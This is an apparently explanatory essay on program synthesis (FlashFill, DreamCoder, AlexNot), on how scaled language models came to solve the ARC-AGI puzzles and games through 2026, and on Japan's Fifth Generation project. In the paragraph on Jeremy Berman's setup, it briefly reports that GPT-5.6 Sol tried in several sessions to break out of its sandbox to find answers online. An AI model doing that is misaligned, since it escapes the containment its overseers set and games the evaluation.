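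Learning a program from one example is difficult because many programs usually fit it. Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge* describes a user who wants to turn "Rick Rashid" into "Rashid, R." The final R could be the initial of the first name, the initial of the surname, or a fixed letter. For "Grace Hopper", these three readings give "Hopper, G.", "Hopper, H." and "Hopper, R." According to Microsoft, FlashFill generates millions of small programs for each situation, then uses machine learning to rank them. It can handle so many because it stores their parts instead of writing out each program. If an output has ten parts and each could come from four places, there are about a million possible programs (4¹⁰), but a table of 40 entries describes them all.

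FlashFill works well partly because the edits are short, the user can see a wrong guess at once, and a second example is usually enough to correct it. It also works because an expert spent a long time designing a language in which the right programs are short. Doing the same for drawing, physics or ARC puzzles would require designing another language for each.

### How DreamCoder builds its own vocabulary

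*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system meant to do more of that design work itself. By the paper's rule of thumb, the effort of a search is roughly its breadth raised to the power of its depth, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the size of the program. A library of ready-made functions reduces depth by making programs shorter, though it adds some choices at each step. A neural network reduces breadth by giving most of those choices a low probability. DreamCoder learns both the library and the network in a repeating cycle of one "wake" phase and two "sleep" phases.

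In the wake phase, the system takes a batch of tasks, most of which consist of a few inputs with their correct outputs. The network ranks programs for each task by probability, and the search tries the most probable first. The system keeps up to five programs that fit each task, preferring short ones. In the first cycle, it solves only the easy tasks.

The first sleep phase, abstraction, looks for code that the solutions have in common. Suppose DreamCoder has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In a very basic language, both programs have to spell out a loop that stops if the list is empty and otherwise changes the first number and continues with the rest. The programs differ only in how they change each number. Abstraction pulls out the shared loop and adds it to the library as a new function, which programmers call *map*. This shortens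 both solutions and many programs that the system has not yet found.

The system decides what to add by compression, choosing the library that minimizes the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, a ten-symbol fragment that appears in six solutions takes up 60 symbols. Defining it once and calling it six times by a one-symbol name takes 16. A ten-symbol fragment that appears only once is not worth adding, since the definition and the call would take 11 symbols instead of ten.

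The shared code is often hidden because two programs can do the same thing but be written differently. DreamCoder therefore has to consider rewritten versions of each solution, and in the *map* example there are about 10¹⁴ of them. Ellis and colleagues devised a data structure that stores the pieces these versions share, which lets it represent the whole set with a million nodes. The computer builds it in minutes, whereas listing the versions one by one would take centuries.

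The second sleep phase, dreaming, trains the network. DreamCoder usually has only 100 to 200 real tasks, far too few for this, so it invents more. It combines library functions at random and runs the resulting program on inputs from the real tasks. For example, a random program that doubles every number and then reverses the list turns 1, 2, 3 into 6, 4, 2. The invented task is to find a program that turns the first list into the second. Half of the training material comes from invented tasks and the rest from real tasks that the system has solved.

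DreamCoder already has a program for each invented task, but it searches for a solution anyway and trains the network on what it finds, because the original programs are random and often clumsy. One might reverse a list three times, for example, where the search would find a program that reverses it once. The network therefore learns one simple way to write each function instead of spreading its probability over many equivalent versions.

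DreamCoder built up its library in steps as it learned to sort a list of numbers, Chollet's example of a job for a program. It first learned *filter*, which keeps the items that pass a test. It used *filter* to build a function for the maximum (a number is the maximum if filtering the list for larger numbers leaves nothing). It then used both functions to build one for the nth largest number. After six cycles it could sort with a program of five function calls that takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on, so the list 4, 9, 2 becomes 9, 4, 2.

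The search for this program took less than ten minutes. Written in the starting vocabulary, the same program has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. The rule of thumb shows why a shorter program is so much easier to find. If the starting language had 16 functions and the library added 20, there would be about 60 million ways to make five calls with the library (36⁵), compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to make 32 calls without it (16³²).

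### What DreamCoder learned, and what it was given

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including lists and text editing. For text editing, they used 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. Before any learning, the system solved 3.7 per cent of them within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other tasks, it solved 79.6 per cent, in 40 seconds on average. The best general-purpose entrant in the competition had solved 82.4 per cent with an hour and eight processors for each problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3 per cent. The competition also provided a different hand-made vocabulary for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them. Specialised text solvers such as FlashFill were still better at this kind of task, and already had near-perfect scores on newer problems.

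DreamCoder made its largest gains in drawing pictures with a simulated pen and planning how to build towers of toy blocks. It solved nearly all of the test tasks in both, while no rival or cut-down version solved more than 60 per cent. Its library came to include polygons and spirals for the drawings and arches and staircases for the towers. In every domain compared, removing either the library or the network reduced the number of test tasks solved.

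In physics, DreamCoder had to find 60 laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It started with arithmetic and a few ways of handling lists, and after eight cycles it had found 93 per cent of them. It first built up the basics of vector algebra and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Newton's task was harder because he had to work out which quantities mattered, while DreamCoder received clean numbers for the right quantities, in units that make the physical constants disappear. Its use of vectors is more impressive, since it started without the concept and developed it because doing so shortened its solutions.

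Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors, but one experiment took five days on 64 processors, or about a year of processor time. In that experiment, Ellis and colleagues set the system 20 introductory programming exercises, starting it with little more than recursion (a way for a function to call itself) and a few operations from Lisp, a programming language from the 1950s. The system solved all 20 and reinvented the standard list functions along the way. At the rate implied by AlexNot's costs, the experiment would cost roughly $37. But a year of processor time is a lot of searching for 20 beginners' exercises, and harder material would need longer programs.

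Ellis and colleagues concluded that learning so much from so little was "unlikely to be our best route to AI". They would rather build in broadly useful tools from the start, along with the sense of objects, space and other agents that infants seem to have. In their other experiments, they chose a starting vocabulary for each domain, such as a pen for drawing or a hand for stacking blocks. To fit curves, they added adjustable numbers that the system tuned by gradient descent. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) surveys the many systems that mix symbolic search and gradient-based training in this way. To adapt DreamCoder to the ARC puzzles, other researchers first had to design a new language for coloured grids. Sutton's objection to built-in human knowledge therefore still applies to DreamCoder, although it has much less of that knowledge than FlashFill.

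It is also unclear how well the method would work with a large library. For list problems, DreamCoder added about 20 functions. A general system might need 10,000, and there are 10²⁰ ways to choose five calls from that many. The search would then depend almost entirely on how well the network learned when each function is likely to be useful. DreamCoder learned each domain separately, and Ellis and colleagues left open whether one system could learn many at once. Ndea's 2025 design closely resembles DreamCoder, with a growing library and a neural guide, so the same question applies to it.

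### AlexNot: search without a neural network

Case and Danger left out the neural guide to see how far a system could get without deep learning. AlexNot works on ARC puzzles, in which two to six pairs of before-and-after grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. It searches for the programs that best compress the puzzle, so both length and errors count against a candidate.

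A made-up puzzle with three pairs of 6-by-6 grids illustrates this kind of scoring. Each input is black except for four red cells, none directly opposite another, and each output is the input's mirror image with blue cells in place of the red ones. Identifying one of the 36 cells takes 6 bits and giving one of ARC's ten colours takes 4 bits, so correcting a wrong cell takes 10 bits. Each symbol in a program takes 4 bits, and "recolour red blue" counts as three symbols.

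| Program | Program length (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the grid alone | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Mirror | 4 | 120 | 124 |
| Recolour red blue | 12 | 240 | 252 |
| Mirror, then recolour red blue | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The last program has by far the lowest total, and running it on the test grid gives the answer. Mirroring alone nearly halves the total, so a search guided by the score would find that step and then the recolouring. But recolouring alone slightly raises the total, even though it is half of the solution. In a puzzle where every correct first step raised the total, a search that kept only improvements would reject all of them.

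AlexNot's evolutionary search is one way around this. It keeps a population of programs, changes them at random and favours those with better scores, so a program that looks poor at first can survive long enough to become part of a good one. AlexNot's core-knowledge pattern-matchers, which cover concepts such as movement, counting and sameness, also guide the search. In the puzzle above, a pattern-matcher that compared colours would find red only in the inputs and blue only in the outputs, and could propose the recolouring immediately. The pattern-matchers do the job of DreamCoder's network, but Case and Danger built them in, whereas DreamCoder had to train its network.

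AlexNot produces a range of possible answers with estimated probabilities. In the usual reading of minimum description length, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so the mirror-only program above has practically no chance. When the examples are less informative, two rules can have nearly equal probabilities. Having both is then useful because the ARC contests allow two attempts at each answer.

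AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 13.33 per cent. It used 30 seconds of processor time on each puzzle, and the whole set cost less than half a cent. The test's designers had removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, and most of the remaining puzzles combine two or more rules, so blind enumeration would probably have scored close to zero.

ARC Prize reports that the leading entries in the 2025 contest, with which Case and Danger compare AlexNot, scored 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. These scores are not quite comparable with AlexNot's, because the contest entries faced private puzzles, while AlexNot was tested on public ones, which anyone can study when designing a system. Even a careful designer who tries many versions of a system on the same 120 puzzles will tend to keep the versions that happen to suit those puzzles.

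The other main result came from the contest site Kaggle, where the test puzzles are hidden. AlexNot attempted all 240 puzzles in under five minutes, which left nearly all the allotted time for NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. Together they scored 31.53 per cent. NVARC's winning score was 24.0 per cent, but the puzzles may have been different, so the gap of about 7.5 points only roughly indicates what AlexNot added. Some gain is plausible, because program searchers and networks that answer directly often solve different puzzles. Both scores are now far below the 87.22 that the language-model agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reached on the 2026 public leaderboard.

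### Finding equations in noisy data

Case and Danger also made a version called AlexNot-ODE, which looks for ordinary differential equations. These describe how fast something changes. A cup of coffee, for instance, cools at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than the room:

dT/dt = −k(T − room temperature)

A machine looking for this law would have only a series of temperature readings, from which it would have to find both the form of the equation and the constant k. AlexNot-ODE rediscovered real equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy data of this general kind.

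This is good evidence that the method works on more than coloured grids. It is a smaller advance in finding equations, where evolutionary search already has a long record. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts genetic programming, which evolves programs and dates back to at least 1992, among the most successful general approaches. It also describes AI Feynman, a 2020 system that used neural networks and tests for symmetry to simplify a problem before searching for the formula. Rediscovery is also easier than discovery, because the researchers already know which operations the equation needs and can recognise the right answer.

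With noisy data, the shortest equation that fits may be the wrong one. A population with plenty of room grows at the rate rP, where P is its size and r is a constant. If the environment can support at most K individuals, a common model is rP(1 − P/K). While P is below 1 per cent of K, the two rates differ by less than 1 per cent, which is too little to detect in most field data because of noise. Minimum description length would then favour the shorter equation, and its forecasts would fail badly as the population approached K. Methods in which a network writes the equation have a similar problem. As *MOSAIC-SR* notes, a formula can fit the data very closely without being the right one.

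Case and Danger write that they "do not think our field should return to pure-symbolic AI". They offer AlexNot as a proof of concept for using more symbolic reasoning alongside neural networks, and sketch a system that combines language models with DreamCoder and AlexNot. They are partly motivated by the hope that methods that run on ordinary hardware will help prevent a concentration of power in AI. Their position is much closer to Ndea's original plan to combine the two approaches than to its later aim of replacing deep learning.

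### Raw images, open language and long programs

Neither system had to interpret a photograph. An ARC grid is already a table of symbols, with one of ten colours in each cell. DreamCoder's images were simple line drawings and pictures of blocks, and for the block towers it also received the position of every block. Its text tasks covered patterns such as phone numbers and dollar amounts, not paragraphs of English. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they chose problems suited to crisp symbolic solutions and that much real-world data is far messier.

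The programs were also short. A search could find a 200-symbol program within a million tries only if its guide gave each correct symbol a probability of about 93 per cent. Chollet has suggested that 10,000 lines might be enough for AGI. Finding a program of that length within the same limit, at ten symbols a line, would require a probability of 99.986 per cent for each correct symbol.

People write long programs in parts and test each part separately. If a 100,000-symbol program divides into 5,000 parts of 20 symbols, a guide that gives each correct symbol a probability of one half needs at most about five billion tries in total, which would take under an hour and a half at a million a second. But to test a part, the machine has to know what that part is supposed to do. DreamCoder learned to sort by building on easier problems whose solutions used the same pieces, and those problems were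 among the 109 list tasks that researchers had collected to train it. For a problem that nobody has solved, there may be no such set of tasks, and Ellis and colleagues list having the machine set its own intermediate problems as future work. The tasks DreamCoder invents do not serve this purpose, because they only recombine functions already in its library.

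## The ARC tests: how scaled models came to solve the puzzles set against them

Chollet designed each ARC puzzle to be solvable with a short program but not with a large store of memorised answers. For five years, language models did so badly on the puzzles that their scores became his best evidence against scaling. By December 2026, scaled models had solved nearly all of three versions of the test, often by writing short programs.

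### A grid puzzle and a game without instructions

The first test, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) uses one of its easier puzzles as an example. The grids are 9 by 9 cells, and each input is black with a few scattered coloured cells. In the output, every red cell gains a yellow cell at each corner, every blue cell gains an orange cell above, below and on either side, and cells of other colours stay the same. This rule can be written in two lines of code. The solver has to get every cell of the test output right.

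In an ARC-AGI-3 game called ls20, the player steers a block through a maze towards a door. The door opens only when the symbol the player carries matches the one on the door, and certain tiles rotate the carried symbol or change its shape or colour. At each step, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The system has to find out by experiment which cells are the block, what each action does and what counts as winning.

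Every experiment uses up actions, which lowers the score. A system gets 100 per cent if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as a baseline taken from people playing for the first time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the human testers' logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, publishes some puzzles and hides the rest. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, because the puzzles have to be sent to the model owners' servers. It tests contest entries on a private set, using computers with no internet connection.

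### Why low scores counted against scaling

GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent in 2024. Brute-force programs that tried combinations of grid operations had scored up to 50 per cent years earlier, as Chollet points out in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The average person scores 76 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

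Chollet's explanation was that a language model stores millions of small programs, then retrieves and applies the one that fits the prompt. Further training adds more programs, but the rule of an ARC puzzle is not among them. The solver has to combine familiar steps into a new program on the spot, and he thought language models could not do that.

The evidence fitted this explanation, but it came from models that answered without first working through the puzzle. Their scores showed that making such models bigger helped little. This did not establish the broader conclusion people drew, that neural networks could not solve the puzzles.

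### From o3 to the 2026 grand prize

On 20 December 2024, the foundation announced that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 75.7 per cent on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It made six attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $26. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5 per cent at $4,560 a puzzle. People solved such puzzles for about $5 each. OpenAI had trained the model on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training.

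Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, but said it did not vindicate scaling, because "simply scaling up the things we were doing from 2019 to 2023" would never have produced it. He guessed that o3 uses a language model to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning, each a kind of program in ordinary language. That would make it similar to the method he and Knoop had recommended two months earlier, but he saw two important differences. A computer cannot run a program written in English to see whether it works, so another model has to judge it. He also thought o3 relied on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled. Later systems removed the first difference by writing code that a computer could run.

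The foundation was already preparing a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, which it announced on ARC Prize's *Blog* on 24 March 2025. The test keeps the format of grids and examples, but most of its puzzles combine several rules. The average person scores 60 per cent, while the best AI systems at the launch scored under 4 per cent.

The table shows the later results. Its 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's review of that year's contest (2025), and its July 2026 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation released the final contest results on 4 December 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported them.

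| Date | System | Set | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC (contest winner) | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | about $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 90.4% | – |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen (contest winner) | Private | 91.25% | at most about $0.42 |

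The last cost is an upper limit, based on the computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, that ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives for contest systems. Four teams passed the contest's target of 85 per cent within the limits, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

In December 2025, ARC Prize, which organises the test, judged that high accuracy on these puzzles had become mostly a matter of engineering, but that high accuracy at low cost still needed new scientific ideas. A year later, contestants had achieved high accuracy at low cost, sooner than the organisers had reason to expect.

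### Programs that a model writes, tests and revises

Many of these gains came from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops, in which a system drafts a program for one puzzle, tests it on the examples and uses the errors to improve the draft. Suppose the first draft for the red-and-blue puzzle paints all eight neighbours of each red cell yellow. The test shows four extra yellow cells around each red one, so the model writes a second draft that paints only the corners. The loop ends when a program reproduces every example.

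The difference from DreamCoder is mainly in the quality of the guesses. A guide that gave each correct symbol a probability of 99 per cent would write a 200-symbol program correctly about once in seven or eight tries, so it would need hardly any search. A language model trained on large amounts of code can come close to this for short Python programs, and nobody has to design a special language of grid operations for it.

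As with FlashFill, a program can pass every example and still be wrong, for instance if the yellow and orange decorations overlap only in the test grid. According to The Decoder, Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, combines several independent runs to make the answer more reliable. Its loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31 to 54 per cent, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30.

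By 2026, contestants had fitted a similar process into the contest's budget. In the system Frieder describes, several agents build and test programs in separate workspaces, and a "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. The system uses an open Chinese language model with 176 billion parameters. To run it on four modest graphics cards, the team removed some of the model's specialised parts, stored most of the others at three bits per parameter, and retrained the smaller model to imitate the original. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary engineering choices of this kind rather than to any single component, and gives no sign of a new theory of learning.

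### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, and every leading model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, describes how the models failed. They identified the immediate effect of an action but did not derive a general rule from it, or they misidentified the game as a different, familiar one. Sometimes they completed a level without working out how the game worked. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this score "scandalous" for a model from a generation that could refute a conjecture by Erdős.

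Part of the trouble came from the harness, the software that stores a model's notes, runs its code and feeds results back to it. OpenAI found that the foundation's standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output.

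The foundation had deliberately kept its harness simple to make the models' weaknesses visible and comparisons between companies fair. According to Noqta, a technology site, Chollet distinguishes general settings that any developer can switch on from harnesses built for one benchmark. The distinction matters because, in the foundation's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and 0 per cent on another when using a harness designed around particular public games.

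*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reported scores under two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The table also includes Opus 5's July score and the December scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
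|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The standard scores are better for comparing companies, but the higher scores seem more relevant for judging whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

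Astra's run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,098 for the whole semi-private set, and its run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. With less thinking, at medium effort under the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent and cost more, at $48,090, because it needed more moves and each move required another call to the model.

### Writing down the rules of a game

Some teams told their models to treat each game as a physicist would treat a new phenomenon. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how those properties change with each action, and checks the predictions against everything that has happened so far. In ls20, a program might predict that a certain tile turns the symbol by 90 degrees. If the symbol also changes colour,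 the program is wrong and the model has to revise it. Once the program is reliable, the model can test plans in it without using up actions in the real game.

Schema reached 99 per cent on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are somewhat generous, because the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and because the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

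Other results suggest that a strong model does not need so much direction. Jeremy Berman, a developer, gave Opus 5 little more than an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of the game. The model scored 96.2 per cent on the public games for $540 in total, according to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). It wrote 269 programs, totalling nearly 12,700 lines. It wrote code to interpret the screen for all 25 games and a working simulator for nine of them, although Berman had asked for neither. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7 per cent in the same setup, and in seven of its 25 sessions it tried to break out of its sandbox to look for answers online.

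The pattern is similar with smaller models. Tufa Labs won the contest's first milestone prize with "The Duck", in which an open model of 27 billion parameters plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports the team's observation that the model did worse with hand-made tools and better when it improvised, which is close to what Sutton would have predicted. Tufa Labs went on to win the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with a score of 72.56 per cent.

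*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on whether the programs matter. In a controlled experiment, it compared four versions of one agent on the public games. The first kept its theory of the game in words. The second had to keep the theory as a running program. The third was also told to simplify that program from time to time, as a rough version of minimum description length. The fourth had to simplify the program and also make it reproduce every past screen exactly. All four could write and run code at any time, so the experiment tested the value of keeping the theory itself as code.

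The version with exact checking did best with both models in the main study, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at both levels of effort, though sometimes only narrowly and at much greater expense. Requiring a program alone did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 the version that used words did better. A stronger model or more reasoning often helped more than any of the requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version that used words completed every level with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. So checking a theory against the record seems to help most, and the strongest models can do enough of that without an official program.

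Astra built its compact symbolic models of the games without any of this prompting. According to ARC Prize, it wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan moves. A made-up example for ls20 would be "T: sym +90; door iff sym = lock". Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Such notes may not fully explain how the network chose its moves, but they are explicit, short and evidently useful.

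### Two readings of the results

Many people in the field would now say that scaled networks have learned to make symbolic models themselves, so no separate laboratory is needed to produce them. Astra's notes and Berman's 269 programs support this view, as does the speed with which elaborate harnesses have become unnecessary. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) replaced a team of six specialised agents, which had 1,821 lines of instructions and a 4,690-line engine for checking predictions, with a single agent given 50 lines of guidance. The single agent scored 85.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $20 a game.

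The other reading is that the explicit programs solved the puzzles, and that a better learner could have found those programs with far less data and money. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Search and checking during the test raised the scores, and advocates of program synthesis had long recommended both.

Cost used to be a strong argument for this second view, but it is now a weak one. o3 cost about five times as much per puzzle as a person, but Chen's system solved harder puzzles for less than a tenth of what a person cost. Using explicit programs is not always cheaper either. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research in which a model that just searched a log of the game used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens (the word-pieces that providers charge for) than Schema and another specialised harness with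 similar scores. AlexNot is far cheaper than any of these systems, but it solves far fewer puzzles.

The argument about data is stronger, because the price of running a contest entry excludes the cost of training its language model. Faisal reports that a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, though it is about 2,300 times smaller than the model Frieder used. It may still have been trained on many puzzles, since contestants often generate large numbers of artificial ones. But its score shows that a system can solve a fair share of the benchmark's puzzles without first being trained on text from the internet.

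Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained for an hour and a half on the ARC puzzles alone, with the test answers hidden. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of that puzzle, and solves 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

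All three give some support to the hope of a more efficient learner, and CompressARC even uses minimum description length. But Vakde's model and CompressARC are neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and CompressARC does not search through programs. These two are better evidence for small networks than for replacing networks with programs. The gap between 35.69 and 91.25 per cent is also large, and so far only systems built on large pretrained models have closed it.

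Training on similar puzzles complicates both readings. ARC files represent colours as digits. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had learned a good deal about ARC in training, and suspected that this was inflating scores on the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that all seven systems tested on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 did worse on the second, with relative drops of 23 to 77 per cent. Their scores should have fallen less if they had fully learned to handle new rules.

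If the models did practise on thousands of similar puzzles, their scores are weaker evidence of how they would handle truly new problems, and the complaint about data becomes stronger. ARC-AGI-3 is the best available check, because the format was new and the games behind the official scores are hidden. Scaled models went from under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent on it in little more than five months. A company could have built hundreds of practice games modelled on the public ones in that time, so the models may still have trained on similar games. But to raise the hidden-game scores, such practice would have had to teach a general skill of working out unfamiliar games, which is most of what the test was meant to measure.

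On balance, the results favour the first reading on whether a separate laboratory is needed. Chollet was right that solving these puzzles requires assembling new programs on the spot, but if he expected scaled networks to be unable to do this, he was wrong. The ARC scores give little direct support to Ndea's remaining argument, which is about training data.

### Chollet's answer and ARC-AGI-4

Chollet never offered the puzzles as a final test. When o3 succeeded in 2024, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI did not amount to AGI, and that AGI would arrive when it became "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He also took o3's success as confirmation that guided search over programs works. His later explanation, that the models had trained on tasks with checkable answers, fits the puzzles and games well because both give clear feedback.

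This position is consistent, but it makes his view hard to refute with any one result. Each new test has also lasted less time than the one before, from five years for ARC-AGI-1 to well under two for ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months for ARC-AGI-3. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize had said that solving it would probably require new ideas, but it mostly required better models with a working memory of their own reasoning.

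The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The organisers accept that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and give the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. Such a proof almost certainly needed new ideas, so the test will have to define invention more narrowly. It may also be less persuasive than the earlier versions, because most people can solve those puzzles but few have ever invented anything. If ordinary people also fail the new test, a machine's failure would be much weaker evidence that machines lack something people have.

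## The Fifth Generation project and Cyc: symbolic programmes of the 1980s

Two earlier attempts to build intelligence from explicit symbols were far larger than Ndea. Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and built computers that could apply logical rules very fast. Cyc began in the United States two years later and set out to write down common sense as millions of such rules. In both projects people had to supply the rules, whereas Ndea aims to build a machine that finds them itself.

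### Japan's bet on logic programming

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and the country's computer makers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. It had ten years to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had conceived the project at a government laboratory, borrowed about 40 engineers and scientists, all under 35, from the leading companies. Japan also wanted prestige from the project. Ehud Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist who visited ICOT in its first year, recalled the hope that original research would answer the charge that Japan only exploited foreign ideas.

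ICOT's central working hypothesis, as Kazunori Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes it, was logic programming. In this style of programming, a program is a list of facts and rules, and the computer runs it by trying to prove a statement from them. Here is a small example about trains:

```
train(tokyo, sendai)
train(tokyo, nagoya)
train(nagoya, kyoto)
reach(X, Y) if train(X, Y)
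reach(X, Y) if train(X, Z) and reach(Z, Y)
```

Suppose the statement to prove is reach(tokyo, kyoto), meaning that a traveller can get from Tokyo to Kyoto. The first rule needs a direct train, and there isn't one. The second rule needs a train from Tokyo to some city Z and a way to get from Z to Kyoto. The computer takes the first train on the list, which sets Z to Sendai. No trains leave Sendai, so this attempt fails. The computer goes back to the last point where it had a choice and tries Nagoya. A direct train runs from Nagoya to Kyoto, which completes the proof.

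The programmer never had to write a method for finding routes. The same five lines can list every city a traveller can reach from Tokyo if the question leaves the destination blank. Since the attempts through Sendai and Nagoya don't depend on each other, two processors could work on them at the same time. ICOT wanted to do this on a very large scale. It measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one step of the kind above. A typical workstation of the time ran at about 100,000, and ICOT aimed for between 100 million and a billion.

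The researchers also wanted a language in which they could write an entire operating system. This is awkward in a language that keeps undoing its choices, because an operating system can't take back a page it has already sent to the printer. Under Shapiro's influence, ICOT moved from Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, to a kind of language that commits to the first alternative whose conditions hold and discards the others. If such a program committed to Sendai in the example, it would never find the route to Kyoto unless the programmer had written out the search in full. The project therefore gave up much of what had made logic programming attractive. Ueda designed the basis for the final language, KL1. *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), published in Communications of the ACM, gives the personal perspectives of nine contributors, including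 Ueda and Shapiro.

### Fast machines that few people needed

ICOT reached its speed target. Its Multi-PSI computer of March 1988 had 64 processors and ran at 5 million inferences per second. The PIM/m of 1992 had 256 processors and ran at 200 million. The number of processors grew fourfold and the speed of each grew tenfold, so most of the improvement came from faster processors.

Ordinary processors were also getting faster, and their makers could spread the cost of each new design over a huge number of customers. Workstations from Sun and chips from Intel were soon faster than the specialised hardware. Buyers also had little reason to want a machine built for logic. Haridi and Sundström note in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that the planners had predicted growing demand in the 1990s for applications that needed a lot of deduction. ICOT built several, including a legal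 reasoning system and a theorem prover, but the predicted market never appeared.

Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the investment between 1982 and 1992 at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Another estimate, which runs to 1994, is slightly under ¥57 billion but only about $320 million, because it assumes an exchange rate of about 178 yen to the dollar instead of 130. On either estimate, the project was cheap by industry standards. IBM spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone.

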